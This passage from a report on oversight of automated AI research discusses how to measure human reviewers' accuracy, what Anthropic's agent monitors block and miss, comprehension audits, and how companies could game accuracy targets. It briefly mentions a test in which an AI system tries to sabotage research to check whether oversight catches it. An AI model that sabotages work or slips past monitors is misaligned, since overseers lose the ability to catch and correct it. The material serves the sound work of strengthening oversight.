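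One of 14 metrics proposed for tracking automated AI research comes close to directly measuring the gap between assisted and unassisted review. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each output, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI assisted the review, and what defects the output had. It would also record how severe each defect was and whether it was found during review, between review and use, or after the output was in use. The company would then publish the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

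For each kind of review, the company could divide the defects found during review by all the defects eventually found. The result would be roughly a catch rate for real work, which would be far more informative than a count of reviews. If defects became more common while the level of review stayed the same, that would suggest the work needed more oversight than before.

The record can't supply an unassisted score. Suppose 6% of changes reviewed without AI turn out to have defects, compared with 3% of those reviewed with it. The assistant may have halved missed defects, or engineers may switch it off only for unusually difficult code. If every review involves AI, there are no unassisted reviews to compare. A log of defects also doesn't give a false alarm rate, and it omits defects that nobody finds. Chan and colleagues add that later checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors.

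A company could fix part of this by randomly choosing a few changes for review without AI. Specialists would then search those changes and a matching set reviewed with AI for remaining defects, putting equal effort into each. This would turn the record into an experiment, though some reviews would be slower.

Two of the other metrics have useful designs. One makes the same comparison as the sample report, between people alone, AI alone, and people with AI, but on research tasks instead of review. The other has an AI system try to sabotage research in a test environment and counts how often the company's oversight catches it. Repeating that exercise with the reviewers' AI tools switched off would show how much of the protection comes from people.

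Chan and colleagues rate the defect record as the most demanding of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. They suggest starting with how researchers spend their time, how much AI is involved in major decisions, and what AI systems are allowed to do without approval. These are easier to collect, but they don't measure whether reviewers are right.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

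In September 2026 both companies released figures on how far AI has taken over their research. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's release included three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development, one of which concerned oversight of its agents.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and about 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. A separate copy of Claude judged how automated each kind of task was.

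In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions. A monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000, before they took effect. A second system looks at what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

Those figures show how much the monitors stop and how little people see, but not how many harmful actions the monitors miss or how often the people who read the 50 transcripts reach the right conclusion. Anthropic could find out with modest effort by adding five transcripts with known answers each week, which would produce about 260 scored judgements in a year. By the earlier calculations, if these were split evenly between assisted and unassisted reading, they would be enough to detect a very large difference between the two, but not a moderate one.

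OpenAI published how often its agents succeed and how often people intervene while the agents work. A low intervention rate may mean that the agents need less help or that people have stopped looking closely. The rate doesn't show how often people should have intervened but didn't. OpenAI's account gives no accuracy figure for human reviewers, with or without tools. Bodkin and colleagues examined both companies' measures and found that none addresses whether staff understand the work. Neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits.

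In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people in depth, and reported both hope and concern. These opinions are useful, but they can't replace a test, as the simulated office study showed.

### Fewer comments per line of code

The best data available outside the companies measure how much reviewers write. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They took the changes that at least one person other than the author had reviewed, and counted the comments such people left on particular lines.

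| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change (calculated) | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change (calculated) | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line have fallen by more than half, mostly because changes have become longer. Reviewers leave about a quarter fewer comments on each change than they did in 2024. Changes with signs of AI use get about as many comments as the rest, but the researchers could detect AI only when it left traces. They found traces in 17% of changes, and the true share of changes made with AI is probably much higher, which makes the comparison less reliable.

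The share of changes that get any human review has held up better. For changes from ordinary contributors that show no sign of AI, it stayed close to 80% throughout. For accounts that merge hundreds of changes a quarter, it fell from about half to 20%. But the share for these accounts was still 44% in June 2026 among repositories that were active in every period, so much of the fall came from changes in which repositories were in the sample.

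Comments are evidence that reviewers are paying attention, but they don't measure accuracy. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment. Better code needs fewer corrections, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems. More comments don't guarantee that reviewers catch more problems either, as the experiment with GPT‑4's code reviews showed. Still, Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which projects with more participation in review had fewer defects after release. A steep fall in comments is a good reason to test reviewers, which is roughly what Bodkin and colleagues propose.

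### Auditing what people understand

Their main proposal is the comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, studies it, and then calls a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice, with the people responsible for it. As in a thesis defence, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

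Somebody must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no single person has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field as a whole can't. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release anything.

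Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software ignores experiments that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, the software turns out to fill in an unfinished experiment's missing scores with the median of the others, so a model that never completed its safety test could be chosen. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. Every code change had been reviewed on time, so ordinary process records would have looked fine.

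In a second fictional case, an engineer discards an odd result without being able to justify it, but the team passes the audit because the engineer knows exactly what was done and what remains unexplained. The audit therefore tests whether a team understands its work, and a team that makes mistakes can still pass. It also covers work that people directed themselves, whereas a reviewer often has to judge unfamiliar work. An organisation that wants to know its reviewers' unassisted catch rate would need a separate test.

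If a quarter of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 chosen at random all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%, so 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding one, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised half, the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits at a 25% failure rate would drop from 99% to 90%.

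Seventeen passes wouldn't rule out a problem, since a failure rate as high as about 16% could still produce them. Auditors are more likely to find failures if they pick work that looks risky, such as that of a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have stopped, but the share that fails won't then represent the whole company.

No frontier developer has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of staff time. They concede that if a pilot found no gaps in understanding, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. Auditors who depend on the developer for income or access may also hesitate to fail it. One way to check an audit's sensitivity would be to slip in work the team had never seen and confirm that the auditors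 noticed.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a related idea from Lin and colleagues (2026), the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a minimum level of understanding below which human oversight exists in name only. Lin and colleagues propose regularly testing people without AI help to check that they are above the threshold, and having institutions take corrective action when they are not. The idea is attractive, but someone still has to set the minimum. Comprehension audits leave that to auditors' judgement, guided by written criteria.

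### Choosing a threshold

An organisation that tracks unassisted accuracy can at least decide in advance how large a fall will make it act. Deciding afterwards makes the fall easier to excuse, because there are always several possible explanations and some are harmless.

Measurement error limits how sensitive the rule can be. With a test the size of the one in the sample report, a rule that called for action after a fall of five points or more would be triggered about once in 15 rounds when nothing had changed, and it would miss half of all real five-point falls. A ten-point rule would almost never be triggered by chance, but it would usually miss real falls of less than ten points.

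Two thresholds would work better than one. A fall of five points could trigger a retest and the checks for harder outputs, staff turnover and reduced effort, which take little time if the alarm is false. A confirmed fall of ten points could trigger limits on what reviewers may approve. The organisation should also set a minimum score, because a loss of three points a year would trigger neither response but would add up to 15 points in five years.

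### Responding to a fall

Regular practice without AI is the most obvious remedy if reviewers have lost a skill. Suppose reviewers in the sample report judge ten changes a day and work unaided for one day a fortnight. At nine extra minutes per change, this practice would add an hour and a half each fortnight, or about 2% of their time. Running the assistant after they give their verdicts would keep the extra flaws they miss on those days from reaching users. The added time matters more where review is already holding up other work, as it is at Anthropic according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The benefit is uncertain because none of the studies described earlier tested how much practice reviewers of AI work need.

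Changing the assistance takes less time. Reviewers do more of the judging themselves if the assistant shows evidence, or withholds its verdict until they have decided. Assisted accuracy may fall at first, since reviewers will no longer accept all of the assistant's good advice. Someone has to decide how many extra errors to accept now in exchange for better human judgement later, and for safety-critical work the acceptable number may be zero.

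Delegating more slowly is the right response when reviewers are competent but the work has outgrown their ability to check it. A company might keep a more capable coding model away from sensitive systems until its reviewers reach a set score on that model's outputs. This is expensive, and it may not slow work overall as much as intended, because people can shift to other work that also needs review. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Within a week, the computing power used for training work on Astra-class models had fallen by a further 59%, but researchers shifted to work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

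The episode also shows that a developer will accept delays for safety. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. Its reasons were the models' capabilities and the security of its systems. No developer has yet made reviewers' accuracy a reason to pause.

Reviewers' unaided skill may not be worth preserving if mistakes are easy to reverse and independent tests show that the assistant is reliable. Few people regret that accountants rarely add up columns by hand. The harm comes later, when the assistant fails in a new way and the people who could have noticed have left. An organisation that accepts this loss of skill should say so, stop describing the process as a human check, and state what now provides the assurance that reviewers used to.

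### How a published target could be gamed

Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher on limits to automated research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. An accuracy target has the same weakness. If a regulator required an unassisted catch rate of 70%, the reviewers in the sample report could raise theirs from 60% just by flagging more readily. Under the signal detection model used earlier, this would increase their false alarm rate from 20% to about 28%.

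Requiring both rates closes that route but leaves others open. A company could pick easier outputs, plant easy-to-spot errors, or train reviewers on examples that resemble the test. It could keep a small, well-practised group to sit the test while everyone else reviews with the assistant. It could allow a search engine that writes AI summaries. None of this requires outright fraud, because each choice has an innocent justification.

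Most of the remedies are the same steps that make any test accurate, such as picking reviewers at random and fixing the scoring rules beforehand. If the target is published, someone outside the company should probably run the test and hold the reference answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could collect data under standard procedures, since companies may otherwise define terms differently or slant their figures.

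They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Companies would have less reason to make their numbers look better if customers and competitors never saw them, but the public couldn't check them either. For reviewer accuracy, it would be reasonable to publish the headline figures and the test's design but give the test outputs only to the outside tester, because outputs can't be reused in the next round once they are published.
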